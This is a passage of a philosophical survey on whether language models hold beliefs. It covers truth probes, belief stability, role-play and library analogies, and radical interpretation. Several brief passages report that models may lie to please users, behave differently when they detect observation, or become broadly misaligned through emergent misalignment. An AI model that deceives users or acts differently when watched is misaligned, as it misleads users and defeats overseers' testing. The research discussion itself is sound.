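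A cleverer adjustment might have hidden the word "not" better, but properties other than truth would still pass the test. One is being both true and widely believed. If "Lyon is in France" has this property with probability 0.9, then it is either false or not widely believed with probability 0.1, and the two add up to 1 as they should. Another is being true in a story. If a novel puts Lyon in Brazil, the sentences that are true in the novel can still be consistent with one another. Adding more complicated sentences to the test would rule out some of these properties, but not one that obeys the same logic as truth.

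### Uniformity and use

Uniformity requires the same reading method to work on every subject. Suppose a company wants to know what a model takes to be true about its job applicants. It has no verified answers about them to train a probe on, so it has to train the probe on another subject, such as cities, and hope that the model marks truth in the same way for people. If the direction of truth flipped between the two subjects, the probe would report the opposite of what the model believed. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is there for our benefit. A model that tracked truth with a different method for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single state that we could call its belief representation. Uniformity alone is also far from enough to identify belief, since a model could mark whether a sentence is in the past tense in the same way on every subject.

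To meet the use requirement, the model must rely on the state as it would rely on a belief. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers then alter the model's internal activity so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" moves towards the false end of the supposed truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is some evidence that it was using the state. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe may have found information that the model carries but does not use.

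It is hard to test whether a model uses a belief, because the effect of changing the belief depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would say different things. Grammar is easier to test. If researchers change a model's internal marking of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". This example also shows that use alone does not make an internal state a belief, since the model uses its marking of plurals and nobody thinks that this marking is a belief.

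### The later claims for a truth direction

The failures with negation led researchers to train probes on more varied sentences. Marks and Tegmark averaged a model's activity for true statements and for false ones, and took the line between the two averages as their direction. To test whether the model uses this direction, they asked it whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, then shifted its activity along the direction and checked whether the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, count this among the results suggesting that probes can overcome many of the earlier problems, at least in sufficiently large models. But Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction could differ between closely related groups of sentences, such as positive and negative statements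 about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity.

According to Friedman and Duede, Bürger and colleagues proposed the explanation that models have two directions connected with truth. One separates true from false statements in general and carries over to topics the probe was not trained on. The other is sensitive to polarity, meaning whether the sentence is affirmative or negated.

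A toy calculation shows how this could produce the early failures. Suppose a true affirmative sentence scores +1 on each direction, a false one scores −1 on each, and negation reverses the score on the polarity-sensitive direction only. Both directions separate true from false affirmative sentences equally well, so a probe trained only on those sentences may add the two scores. It then gives +2 to true affirmative sentences and −2 to false ones, which separates them perfectly. But true negated sentences get +1 − 1 = 0 and false ones get −1 + 1 = 0, so the probe can't distinguish them. Training on both kinds of sentence would reduce the probe's weight on the polarity-sensitive direction to zero.

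If Bürger and colleagues are right, Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed because of how they were trained, and the model may have had a general mark of truth all along. That would support accuracy and uniformity. But the worry about lookalikes would remain, because a direction that separates true from false statements about cities, negated or not, might still track what most people accept rather than truth. Friedman and Duede find no consensus on whether models have beliefs, and on use they cite Goldstein and Levinstein's judgement that the evidence is unclear.

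### How well beliefs hold up together

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) use probes to study how stable a model's beliefs are in light of its other beliefs. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile than its belief about Paris, but the probe readings for the first two statements would not show the difference.

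Their probe sorts statements into true, false or neither, and they treat these as the model's beliefs, its disbeliefs and the matters on which it suspends judgement. To train the probe on the last group, they used statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." For each belief P and each other statement x that the model did not disbelieve, they then probed the model's activity on the sentence "Given x, P." The stability of P is the share of these statements x for which the probability that "Given x, P" is true stays above a threshold, which is the lowest probability the probe gives to any belief. If the Oslo belief stays above the threshold for 88 of 100 such statements, its stability is 0.88.

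Dies and colleagues applied this to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 3 and 72 billion weights. The models came out between February 2024 and March 2025, so they are well behind the best current ones. The median model had an average stability of 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The strength of a belief explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Beliefs that were unusually fragile for their strength in one model also tended to be so in others. This could reflect something about the beliefs, but Dies and colleagues note that it could also come from the sentences and probing method, which all the models shared.

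They found hardly any exact coherence. At most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all the tested rules in any combination of model and subject. This is less damning than it sounds, because the rules leave little room for error when a model is nearly certain. Suppose that the probe's probabilities for P are 0.97 for true, 0.01 for false and 0.02 for neither, and that it gives x a probability of 0.01 of being false. In the three-valued logic that they use, "Given x, P" must then have a probability of between 0.01 and 0.03 of being neither. A slightly noisy probe could easily give 0.04, which breaks the rules.

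Dies and colleagues therefore measured how far each set of readings was from the nearest coherent one. The typical adjustment was 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for definitions. These adjustments are modest, but the researchers warn that even a small one can move a reading across the threshold and so change the stability score. It is also unclear whether the incoherence comes from the model or from the probe they trained and calibrated to produce the readings. They describe the readings as estimates of the model's support for a claim, not as direct observations of its credences.

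If stability is a real feature of the model, it should affect what the model does. To test this, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that the probe rated equally strong but unequally stable. They asked each model whether each belief was true or false, then challenged its answer three times, as a disagreeing user might. At each challenge, they measured how much the probability of the original answer moved in either direction. For each of the three subjects, this probability moved more on average for the less stable beliefs in 10 of the 12 models.

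The median differences were small, between 0.011 and 0.026. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero for 11 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, entirely below zero for one, and included zero for the other 24. The internal readings seem weakly linked to behaviour. The experiment compares readings with behaviour without altering the model's activity, so it gives only indirect support for use.

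### Representing the world without a mark of truth

A model could have beliefs without attaching anything like a truth label to sentences, although the search for a truth direction assumes that it attaches one. A printed map shows Lyon inside France without a label that reads "true", and a model might represent much of its geographical knowledge in a similar way. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that probes could recover the positions of cities and landmarks from the internal activity of Llama 2 models trained only on text. Such a model could still represent where Lyon is even if truth probes failed completely.

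Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet the conditions that the main philosophical theories set for representation. Two of these conditions are that a state must carry information about the world and that it must affect what the system does. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, with no description of the rules or the board. Probes on its activity classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

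The probes might have worked out the board themselves by picking up the list of moves and learning the rules. To test this, the experimenters changed the activity that seemed to stand for a square, and the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board. They also trained a model on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves, and it did equally well on games that began with the fourth.

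Other theories require representations to support ordinary reasoning, or to share the structure of what they represent. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 examples of northerly and easterly positions in a grid of numbers, and it could then correctly name southerly and westerly ones. It seems to have learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid. Some theories hold that a state represents something only if a process like natural selection gave it that function. Goldstein and Levinstein think training qualifies, because it keeps the weights that reduce error. They don't think it matters that training adjusts weights towards lower error, whereas mutations are random.

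Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations. The case is good, but some evidence counts against it. Later work on Othello-GPT suggested that it chooses many of its moves using thousands of narrow rules alongside its model of the board. Vafa and colleagues found that models can do well on existing tests even when their internal maps are not fully coherent. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a believer must also be disposed to act on what it represents, and they think it is an open question whether language models meet this condition. Coding agents carry out long plans, but users set their goals, each session starts from scratch, and their training may have given them separate tendencies rather than a unified set of aims.

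They regard the instability of models' answers as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. They consider the reply that the beliefs are stable and the model is lying, perhaps because it always aims to please whoever is asking. An internal reading could help test this. If the reading for "Lyon is in France" stayed high while the model agreed with one user that Lyon was in Spain and with another that it was in Italy, that would support the claim that the model was lying. If the reading changed with each user, the model would have no stable belief to lie about.

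### From concepts to attitudes

Even a perfect truth probe would reveal only part of a model's psychology. Chalmers calls the larger project propositional interpretability: explaining an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because if the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, since it may believe it, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument.

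Chalmers's test of success is a "thought log", a running record of what the system believes and wants. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible because each belief arguably brings endless others with it. For example, anyone who believes that Lyon is in France arguably also believes that Lyon is in France or pigs can fly. Chalmers would accept a log of only the active or important beliefs and goals.

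He finds that current methods fall well short. Standard probes must be trained separately for each proposition and can't discover one that nobody thought to look for. They also need an answer key, and it isn't obvious how to extend them from beliefs to goals. A few researchers have built probes that read out the parts of a proposition and how they fit together, but only in small artificial settings.

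Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose in advance what to look for. They are networks that learn to re-express a model's internal activity using a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers at Anthropic applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, using up to 34 million units, and found one that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When they amplified that unit, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But the units mostly correspond to concepts, and you can't tell from a list containing "Lyon", "Spain" and "train" whether the model believes that the train goes to Spain.

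Another method finds the activity that makes a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and alters the model so that it answers "Rome". The altered model will also advise a tourist to fly to Rome to see the tower. Yet given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower had moved to Rome would surely name it here too, so the alteration seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

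Chalmers wrote this in early 2025, and newer methods are now available. Goldstein and Levinstein describe activation oracles, which are language models trained to take another model's activity as input and answer questions about it in plain English. Researchers could use them to ask about goals as easily as about beliefs, without a new probe for each proposition. But this raises the question of how to check the oracle's answers, which may be fluent but false, like those of any other chatbot.

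### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede argue that all such methods are too fragile to settle what a model believes unless researchers anchor them in behaviour across many settings. They worry partly that probes find what researchers train them to find. In the Othello work, results changed considerably when researchers labelled the squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A probe for what experts believe might likewise do as well as a probe for truth, and we could not tell from the model's internal activity which description was right.

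They also point out that a probe may not distinguish belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance. Accepting something means treating it as settled when acting, whether or not one believes it. A hiker may believe that a footbridge is sound but treat it as unsafe when she has a child with her. Acceptances guide action, occur on every topic and have to be fairly coherent, so they could satisfy much of Herrmann and Levinstein's list. But acceptances can shift with the stakes, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change. Telling the two apart requires observing the subject in different situations, which training a probe on a list of labelled sentences doesn't involve.

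Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from critics of a narrow focus on brain circuits in neuroscience. These critics argued that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather, because one has to see birds fly before working out what feathers contribute. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompts, the available tools and the earlier conversation, and recording what the model does. They accept that internal methods are worth pursuing but deny that these provide even the largest part of the explanation.

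The best reply is that researchers can use probes in different situations too. Suppose a model is helping someone catch a train from a village whose station may have closed. Researchers could raise the stakes by adding that the traveller will miss her sister's wedding if she is stranded. In another run, they could add a timetable that lists trains from the station, without changing the stakes. The internal reading for "the station is open" looks like a belief if it rises with the timetable and stays the same when the wedding is added, but more like an acceptance if the wedding alone lowers it. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use already requires a link to behaviour, and they could add such a requirement without abandoning their approach.

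This concedes a good deal to Friedman and Duede. The reply works only if the probe keeps measuring the same thing when the conversation changes, and the main evidence for that would be that its readings still predict and control what the model does. But, as they also mention, a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it. It could then agree that the station was closed because it took this to be the answer the testers wanted, and its behaviour would be a poor guide to what it believed about the trains.

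## The view that the answers are not the model's own beliefs

Some doubters think of a chatbot's answers as an actor's lines. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) points out that we can say Hamlet kills Polonius because he believes the man behind the curtain is Claudius, without supposing that the actor believes it. Other doubters compare the chatbot to a library, say that it only predicts text, or think that its answers shift too easily to express a belief. Someone can accept one of these four arguments and reject the rest.

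### Predicting text and tracking truth

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that truth has no special place in a language model's basic task, which is to produce words that are likely to come next. He considers the prompts "The first person to walk on the Moon was", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" and "Twinkle twinkle". A good model continues them with "Neil Armstrong", "the Shire" and "little star". The first continuation makes a true claim about the world, the second makes a claim that is true only in Tolkien's novels, and the third makes no claim, but the model performs the same task each time.

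Shanahan thinks it is a category mistake to confuse knowing which words come next with knowing a fact. Someone may know that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but they can't know that twinkle twinkle little, because that doesn't mean anything. Similarly, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He doesn't think posttraining makes much difference, since the model then produces words that are likely and that human raters would approve of.

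The distinction is sound, but Shanahan also concludes from it that no mechanism a model uses to predict words can in itself be sensitive to truth. That doesn't follow if, as Levinstein and Herrmann reply, tracking truth can help a model predict text, just as it helped our ancestors leave descendants. They also describe an investor who cares only about profit but still has beliefs about the firms she invests in, because she needs them to make a profit.

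Tracking the truth helps a model predict some texts more than others. In an atlas, the true sentence is usually the likely one, but in a chatty post about the Great Wall of China, the likely sentence may be the false claim that astronauts can see it from the Moon. A good predictor therefore has to track what people write, whether or not it also tracks what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that some conditions favour systems without beliefs, so a description of the training can't settle whether a model has beliefs.

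Shanahan has another reason for doubt, which the reply doesn't address. He holds that nothing counts as a belief about the world we share unless the believer can update it in response to evidence from that world. A person who is unsure about Burundi can look at a map or ask someone who has been there, and she will change her mind if she turns out to be wrong. His example in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) is a pot across the room. A person asked whether it is full of water can walk over and look, but a simple chatbot can't.

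In the 2024 note, Shanahan also rejects a common reading of the earlier paper, denying that he ever meant that a model is "just" a text predictor and therefore can't have beliefs. He asks when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it becomes more appropriate by degrees. It is misleading for a bare model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. For a simple chatbot, it is fine as a loose way of talking. It needs fewer caveats for a system that takes in images, retrieves web pages or runs code, and fewer still for a robot that finds things out by moving around. In *Large Language Models*, an undated overview of his work, Shanahan writes that the chatbot's lack of contact with the world "isn't an inherent limitation".

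Many chatbots now search the web, and coding agents run the programs they write and revise them when a test fails. By Shanahan's standard, it is more appropriate to speak of these systems' beliefs than it was in 2022. He would still advise caution, because a system's contact with the world can be shallow. In the 2022 paper, he warned that a system that says a photograph contains a dog might be responding to a kennel in the picture instead of a dog.

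### An answer as a line in a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot plays characters who can appear to have beliefs, though the system producing them has none. Before the user types anything, the context contains a hidden introduction that describes a helpful assistant. The most likely continuation is whatever such an assistant would say, so the chatbot plays the assistant. If the conversation takes a strange turn, the most likely continuation may come from a different character, such as a rejected lover or the rogue computer of science fiction. They call this role play "all the way down" because they think there is no true voice underneath the characters.

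Shanahan and colleagues' best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot may pick nothing and simply give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, it names something that fits. If she regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character is like the object. At any moment many characters fit the conversation so far, and the chatbot hasn't settled on one.

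Shanahan and colleagues also mention an easy remedy, which is to let the chatbot write down an object where the user can't see it. Models that write hidden reasoning before they answer can do this, so the twenty-questions result may apply only to a particular kind of chatbot, not to language models in general. They also concentrate on models before posttraining, when the assistant is only one of many characters the model can play.

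A more general reply is that playing a character for long enough may be the same as having the character's beliefs. Chalmers distinguishes playing a character from realising it, and connects the difference to how persistent the character is. An actor stops playing Hamlet when the play ends. If a chatbot never dropped the assistant character, and always behaved as someone with the assistant's beliefs would, calling this role play would add no predictions to those made by calling it belief. On Chalmers's view, the chatbot would at least have the assistant's quasi-beliefs. Real chatbots do sometimes drop the assistant character, and Berger and Dung say it is an open question how persistent a character must be.

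The role-play view is hard to test because an excellent role-player behaves like the character it plays, so a model would behave in much the same way whether it was playing a role or expressing its own beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and which says that France are the champions. The model could have an out-of-date belief, or it could be playing a well-informed person from 2018. Researchers also mean different things by role play. Some mean that the model contains representations of its characters' beliefs, while others mean that some answers are role play and the rest express the model's own beliefs. Unless researchers say which version they mean, it is often unclear what would count as evidence against it.

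### What changes inside a model that plays Darwin

If a model were playing Darwin as an actor does, we might expect its internal activity to mark some of Darwin's claims as false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with ten historical figures and five invented types from past eras. For each, they generated false claims that people of the time would have accepted, such as that light waves travel through an invisible "luminiferous aether". They then applied truth probes to the model's internal activity, using a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

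After training on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B took on the right identity in 98.4% of its replies to questions such as where it was born. But the reading for false claims of the period rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, while claims accepted then and still true scored 0.86. The researchers also had the model assert each false claim, then told it that many experts disagreed. It stood by the claim only 14.2% of the time.

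A more thorough method of character training, which starts from a written description of the character's outlook, raised the reading by 0.124. After this training, the model defended the claims 62.3% of the time. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly across many subjects. It raised readings by 0.28 for falsehoods about historical evil, such as denials of atrocities.

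These results support comparing the lightly trained Darwin to an actor, because its statements do not match its internal readings. They also count against role play "all the way down", because some of the model's picture of the world stayed much the same when its role changed. With deeper training, the difference between playing a character and realising it seems to be one of degree. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as a shorthand, and note that the probes may track something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

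A conversation can have a larger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues, including Shanahan, studied Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer, and found a direction in its activity that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. This direction might only have reflected which answer the model was supposed to give, so they included cases in which a user had declared it "opposite day" and the expected answer was the false one. They chose a direction that still picked out the factual answer in those cases.

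They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. By the end, the readings for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences) had reversed, so answers the researchers counted as factual now looked non-factual. The readings for basic science questions, such as whether sound can travel through empty space, barely changed. When they replayed a script in which two models argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect if the text presented it plainly as a story. Lampinen and colleagues consider these results consistent with the model playing a role that the conversation suggests.

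It is not clear why these readings reversed when those in the Darwin study hardly changed. The conversation may have had little to overturn because few texts settle whether a chatbot is conscious, but that does not easily explain why the readings also reversed in a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, where the facts are less open to doubt. The studies also used different models, and a long conversation may change the readings more than a short description of a character does. For now, it seems reasonable to assume that the reading for a claim such as "Lyon is in France" will usually stay the same when the model's role changes, and to be much more careful about claims on the topic of the conversation.

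Shanahan's current position is therefore milder than his phrase "all the way down" suggests. He still recommends describing chatbots as role-playing, so that we can use words like "believes" without forgetting how unlike people these systems are. But Berger and Dung read his 2024 note as allowing that some chatbots may be best described as having beliefs.

### Libraries that write new sentences

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without adding new ideas. Lederman and Mahowald develop her idea into what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models transmit human culture and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If an atlas in a library places Lyon in France, the belief is the mapmaker's. A library can also hold two atlases that disagree without contradicting itself.

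The obvious problem with comparing a model to a library is that models produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald respond with a series of examples involving simple machines. If a page blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still means what the page meant, because its words come from words that a person wrote. Another example is a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names from its stock of text. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false and possibly new, but it is meaningful because its words get their meanings from earlier texts and its structure comes from the sentence about Shakespeare.

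A program that picked single words at random might also print "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence. The sentence as a whole would have no meaning, even though each word did, because nothing about how the program works connects the words. They argue that language models are more like the name-swapping program. The models respond to whether their training text is intelligible, meaning that someone could understand it by the conventions of the language, so a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish.

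This defence works for new sentences made of old words, but it has difficulty explaining new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts using the name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the model followed the instructions, nobody had used the name for him in the training text. In a case that is harder for the defence, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe the picture. No earlier text could have referred to these parts, since they didn't exist until the model drew them.

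Attributing intentions to the model would solve the problem. On a standard theory developed by Saul Kripke, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular thing. If GPT-4 intended to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight", the name refers to him for the same reason a new baby's name refers to the baby. Anything that intends to rename Robespierre presumably has some beliefs about him.

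A bibliotechnist will want to explain how the names a model coins refer to things by appealing to a human's intentions instead of the model's. Lederman and Mahowald consider the raters who help train the model, but they expect that models without this training could also coin names. The developers might have intended the model's words to refer to things, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures that nobody has thought of yet. But then the same model would refer to Robespierre if its developers built it as a chatbot, but not if they built it to measure how probable sentences are. The user who wrote the prompt might have the right intention, but a random process could have produced the same prompt.

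The remaining candidate is the reader, whom they consider the most promising. On one theory, what a text means depends on what someone could learn by reading it. They object that this theory is too permissive. If a species of frog croaked only on nights before rain, and the croak sounded like "rain", we could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be using an English word.

A bibliotechnist could instead deny that the coined names refer to anything. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this view, which, unlike the broader claim that nothing a model writes has meaning, still allows ordinary answers about Lyon to have meaning. But the view is awkward for "Marion Starlight", because according to the prompt the user will try to guess who the person is, and a user who guesses Robespierre seems to be right.

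A better reply may start from the many English texts that introduce a name and then describe whoever bears it. A model could inherit this practice just as it inherits grammar, and the new name would then refer to whoever fits the description, without anyone intending it to. This reply needs a theory of naming that doesn't rely on the namer's intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald say that anyone who denies that models have attitudes must provide one. But the reply is similar to their own account of new sentences, and they claim only that the coined names are some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions.

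### Answers that shift too easily

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to act and react like someone who believes it. Such a person goes to the fridge when she wants a beer, says yes if asked whether there is any, and is surprised to find the fridge empty. An octopus or an alien could have the same belief, since the mechanism behind the dispositions doesn't matter. His view is close to interpretationism, but it starts from the dispositions that go with a particular belief rather than from the theory that best predicts everything a system does.

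Schwitzgebel distinguishes dispositions to behave, to draw conclusions and to have experiences such as surprise. For language models, he sets experience aside and defines a weaker state, "belief*". A model believes* a claim if its answers consistently affirm the claim when it is asked, rely on it for other questions where it is relevant, rarely deny it and usually draw the obvious conclusions from it.

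In 2023 Schwitzgebel applied this to GPT-4 and the periodic table. Cobalt is two places to the right of manganese, but he judged that GPT-4 didn't believe* this, and didn't believe* that iron or technetium was there either, because its answers weren't steady. It did much better on the capital of France. When he suggested that the capital was Nice, GPT-4 contradicted him, and it recommended places other than Paris for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. He concluded that it might believe* that Paris is the capital. He predicted that as answers became steadier, people would speak of models' beliefs more and more, and would drop the asterisk.

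The manganese example is mainly of historical interest now that much stronger models have replaced GPT-4, but the standard behind it still applies. That standard requires more than consistent answers. Someone may sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent and yet react to people as if this were false, and on Schwitzgebel's account she doesn't fully believe what she says. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) reports something similar in models, which made decisions as if they prioritized certain attributes of the options but had only a limited ability to say which ones. Such a model could describe its reasons the same way every time and still be wrong about them.

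### What greater consistency would change

Schwitzgebel's worry about GPT-4 would not apply to a future model that never contradicted itself and always acted on what it said. Someone who thinks full belief also requires feelings such as surprise could still object, and no improvement in the model's answers would meet that objection.

The argument from prediction also depends on facts, but consistent answers alone wouldn't refute it, because they might only reflect consistent training text. Evidence about the model's internal workings would bear more directly on whether it tracks truth. Shanahan's point about contact with the world becomes weaker as engineers give models tools and cameras, whether or not the models' answers become more consistent.

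We would also expect perfect consistency from an actor who never left the role. On Chalmers's view of persistence, a role that the model never dropped in any conversation would amount to quasi-belief. Others will want to know whether the model contains a separate record of what is true beneath the role, as the Darwin experiments suggest, which researchers can continue to test.

Bibliotechnism, which compares language models to libraries, is the view that evidence about consistency would weaken least, because an encyclopedia has no beliefs whether or not it contradicts itself. Experiments could show how reliably a model keeps using the name "Marion Starlight" for the same man, but not whether the model needed an intention to give him that name.

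## What fixes the meaning of an answer: shared language and the principle of charity

Anyone who checks whether a chatbot keeps using "Marion Starlight" for the same man must already know what the rest of its words mean. Similarly, the answers "Lyon is in France", "France is in Europe" and "Lyon is not in Europe" conflict if the chatbot's words mean what ours do. Philosophers asked what could justify that assumption about other people long before the question arose for machines.

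### Translating from nothing

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether people agree. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts, so their agreement also fits "attached rabbit part". She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she would have to translate "same", and the word she takes for "same" might mean "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that conflicting translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that there would be no fact about which was right.

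Donald Davidson extended the problem in 1973 and called it radical interpretation. The interpreter may be able to tell that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what the sentence means. But Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that what people hold true depends on both what they mean and what they believe. The interpreter therefore has one observation and two unknowns, as in the equation x + y = 10, which is why Lewis had to settle Karl's meanings and beliefs together.

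Davidson's solution, which he took from Frank Ramsey's work on decisions, was to hold belief fixed while solving for meaning. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter assumes, until she finds otherwise, that the speaker shares her beliefs about their surroundings and reasons as she does. If both can see a rabbit, she assumes he believes there is a rabbit, and can then work out what he means.

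Davidson thought that interpreters had to be charitable, because we can make sense of a disagreement only against a background of agreement. A friend who knows that Lyon and Paris are French cities can be wrong about the distance between them. If she said that Lyon was soft and made from goat's milk, we would decide that she was talking about a cheese. But charity can't make everyone right about everything. When no reasonable reinterpretation of a speaker's words makes sense of what he says, the interpreter has to attribute a false belief to him. Davidson wrote that the concept of belief is there to "take up the slack" between what people hold true and what is true.

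McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that interpretation needs charity. He argues that if it did, the sceptical worry that we might be wrong about the whole external world would not arise, and it plainly does. He would have an interpreter attribute perceptual experiences first, then beliefs and meanings. This method is hard to apply to a model that has only received text, though cameras might give an interpreter a starting point. Ellis objects that Davidson never justifies his assumption that the conditions for successful interpretation reveal what belief is. This is a problem for interpretationism, but an experimenter who wants to know whether two answers conflict still has to interpret them.

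### From words to sentences

Nobody can interpret a language one sentence at a time, because there is no limit to the number of sentences. According to *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), Davidson required a theory of interpretation to reveal the compositional structure of the language and to be testable on evidence available to the interpreter. He took its form from the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth. A theory for a tiny piece of French might consist of these rules:

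- "Lyon" refers to Lyon, and "Genève" refers to Geneva.
- "Est en France" is true of a thing if and only if that thing is in France.
- A name followed by a predicate makes a true sentence if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to.
- "Il est faux que" followed by a sentence is true if and only if that sentence is false.

It follows that "Lyon est en France" is true if and only if Lyon is in France. The theory also covers sentences the interpreter has never heard, such as "Il est faux que Genève est en France". But she can check only whole sentences against the circumstances in which people hold them true. The rules for single words are hypotheses, and different rules might give the same results.

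### Swapping two cities

Suppose the world contains only two things, Lyon and Geneva. Lyon is in France and Geneva is not, and Lyon is slightly further south. Here are two ways to interpret the same four expressions:

| Expression | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" | Lyon | Geneva |
| "Geneva" | Geneva | Lyon |
| "is in France" | true of Lyon only | true of Geneva only |
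| "is south of" | relates Lyon to Geneva | relates Geneva to Lyon |

On the swapped reading, "Lyon is in France" is still true, because "Lyon" now refers to Geneva and "is in France" is now true of Geneva. "Geneva is in France" is still false, and "Lyon is south of Geneva" is still true. Because "is in France" is true of exactly one thing on either reading, "Something is in France" is still true and "Everything is in France" is still false. The truth value of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth values of its parts, so every sentence keeps its truth value.

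We can also define the swap so that it still works when the facts change. Let the swapped "is in France" be true of a city if and only if the other city is in France. Then "Lyon is in France" is true on the swapped reading if and only if the city other than Geneva, which is Lyon, is in France. If the border moved so that Lyon was no longer in France, the sentence would become false on both readings. An interpreter who knew exactly when people held each sentence true still couldn't tell which reading was right. The method works with any number of things, provided each one has its own stand-in. Quine, Davidson and Hilary Putnam all used versions of this permutation argument.

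Despite this argument, an experimenter can look for contradictions without settling what "Lyon" refers to, as long as each word keeps the same meaning from one answer to the next. Each whole sentence is true in the same circumstances on both readings, so any set of sentences that is consistent on the ordinary reading is also consistent on the swapped one. Likewise, the three answers about Lyon, France and Europe conflict on both readings. Finding out which city the model has beliefs about takes more than checking for contradictions.

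### Ways to narrow the choice

The principle of charity doesn't favor either reading, because both make the speaker right equally often. Simplicity doesn't clearly favor one either, because it may depend on which predicate a person learned first. In our language, "is in France" is shorter than "is such that the other city is in France", but someone who had grown up with the swapped predicate would find it simple, and would need the longer phrase to define ours.

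David Lewis wanted a standard that didn't depend on anyone's language. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he proposed that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that have them really resemble one another. Being an electron, for example, is more natural than being either an electron or a teapot. He thought that when several interpretations fit a speaker's behaviour equally well, we should prefer the one that gives the words more natural meanings. This would rule out many swapped readings, but only for people who accept that some properties are more natural than others whatever language we use.

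A less exotic suggestion is that "Lyon" refers to Lyon because our use of the name traces back to that city. Putnam objected that we could reinterpret "traces back to" along with all our other phrases. Lewis replied that reference depends on whether the link exists, not on whether our sentence about it comes out true. Lewis seems to be right, since a lead connects a dog to its owner whatever anyone means by "lead".

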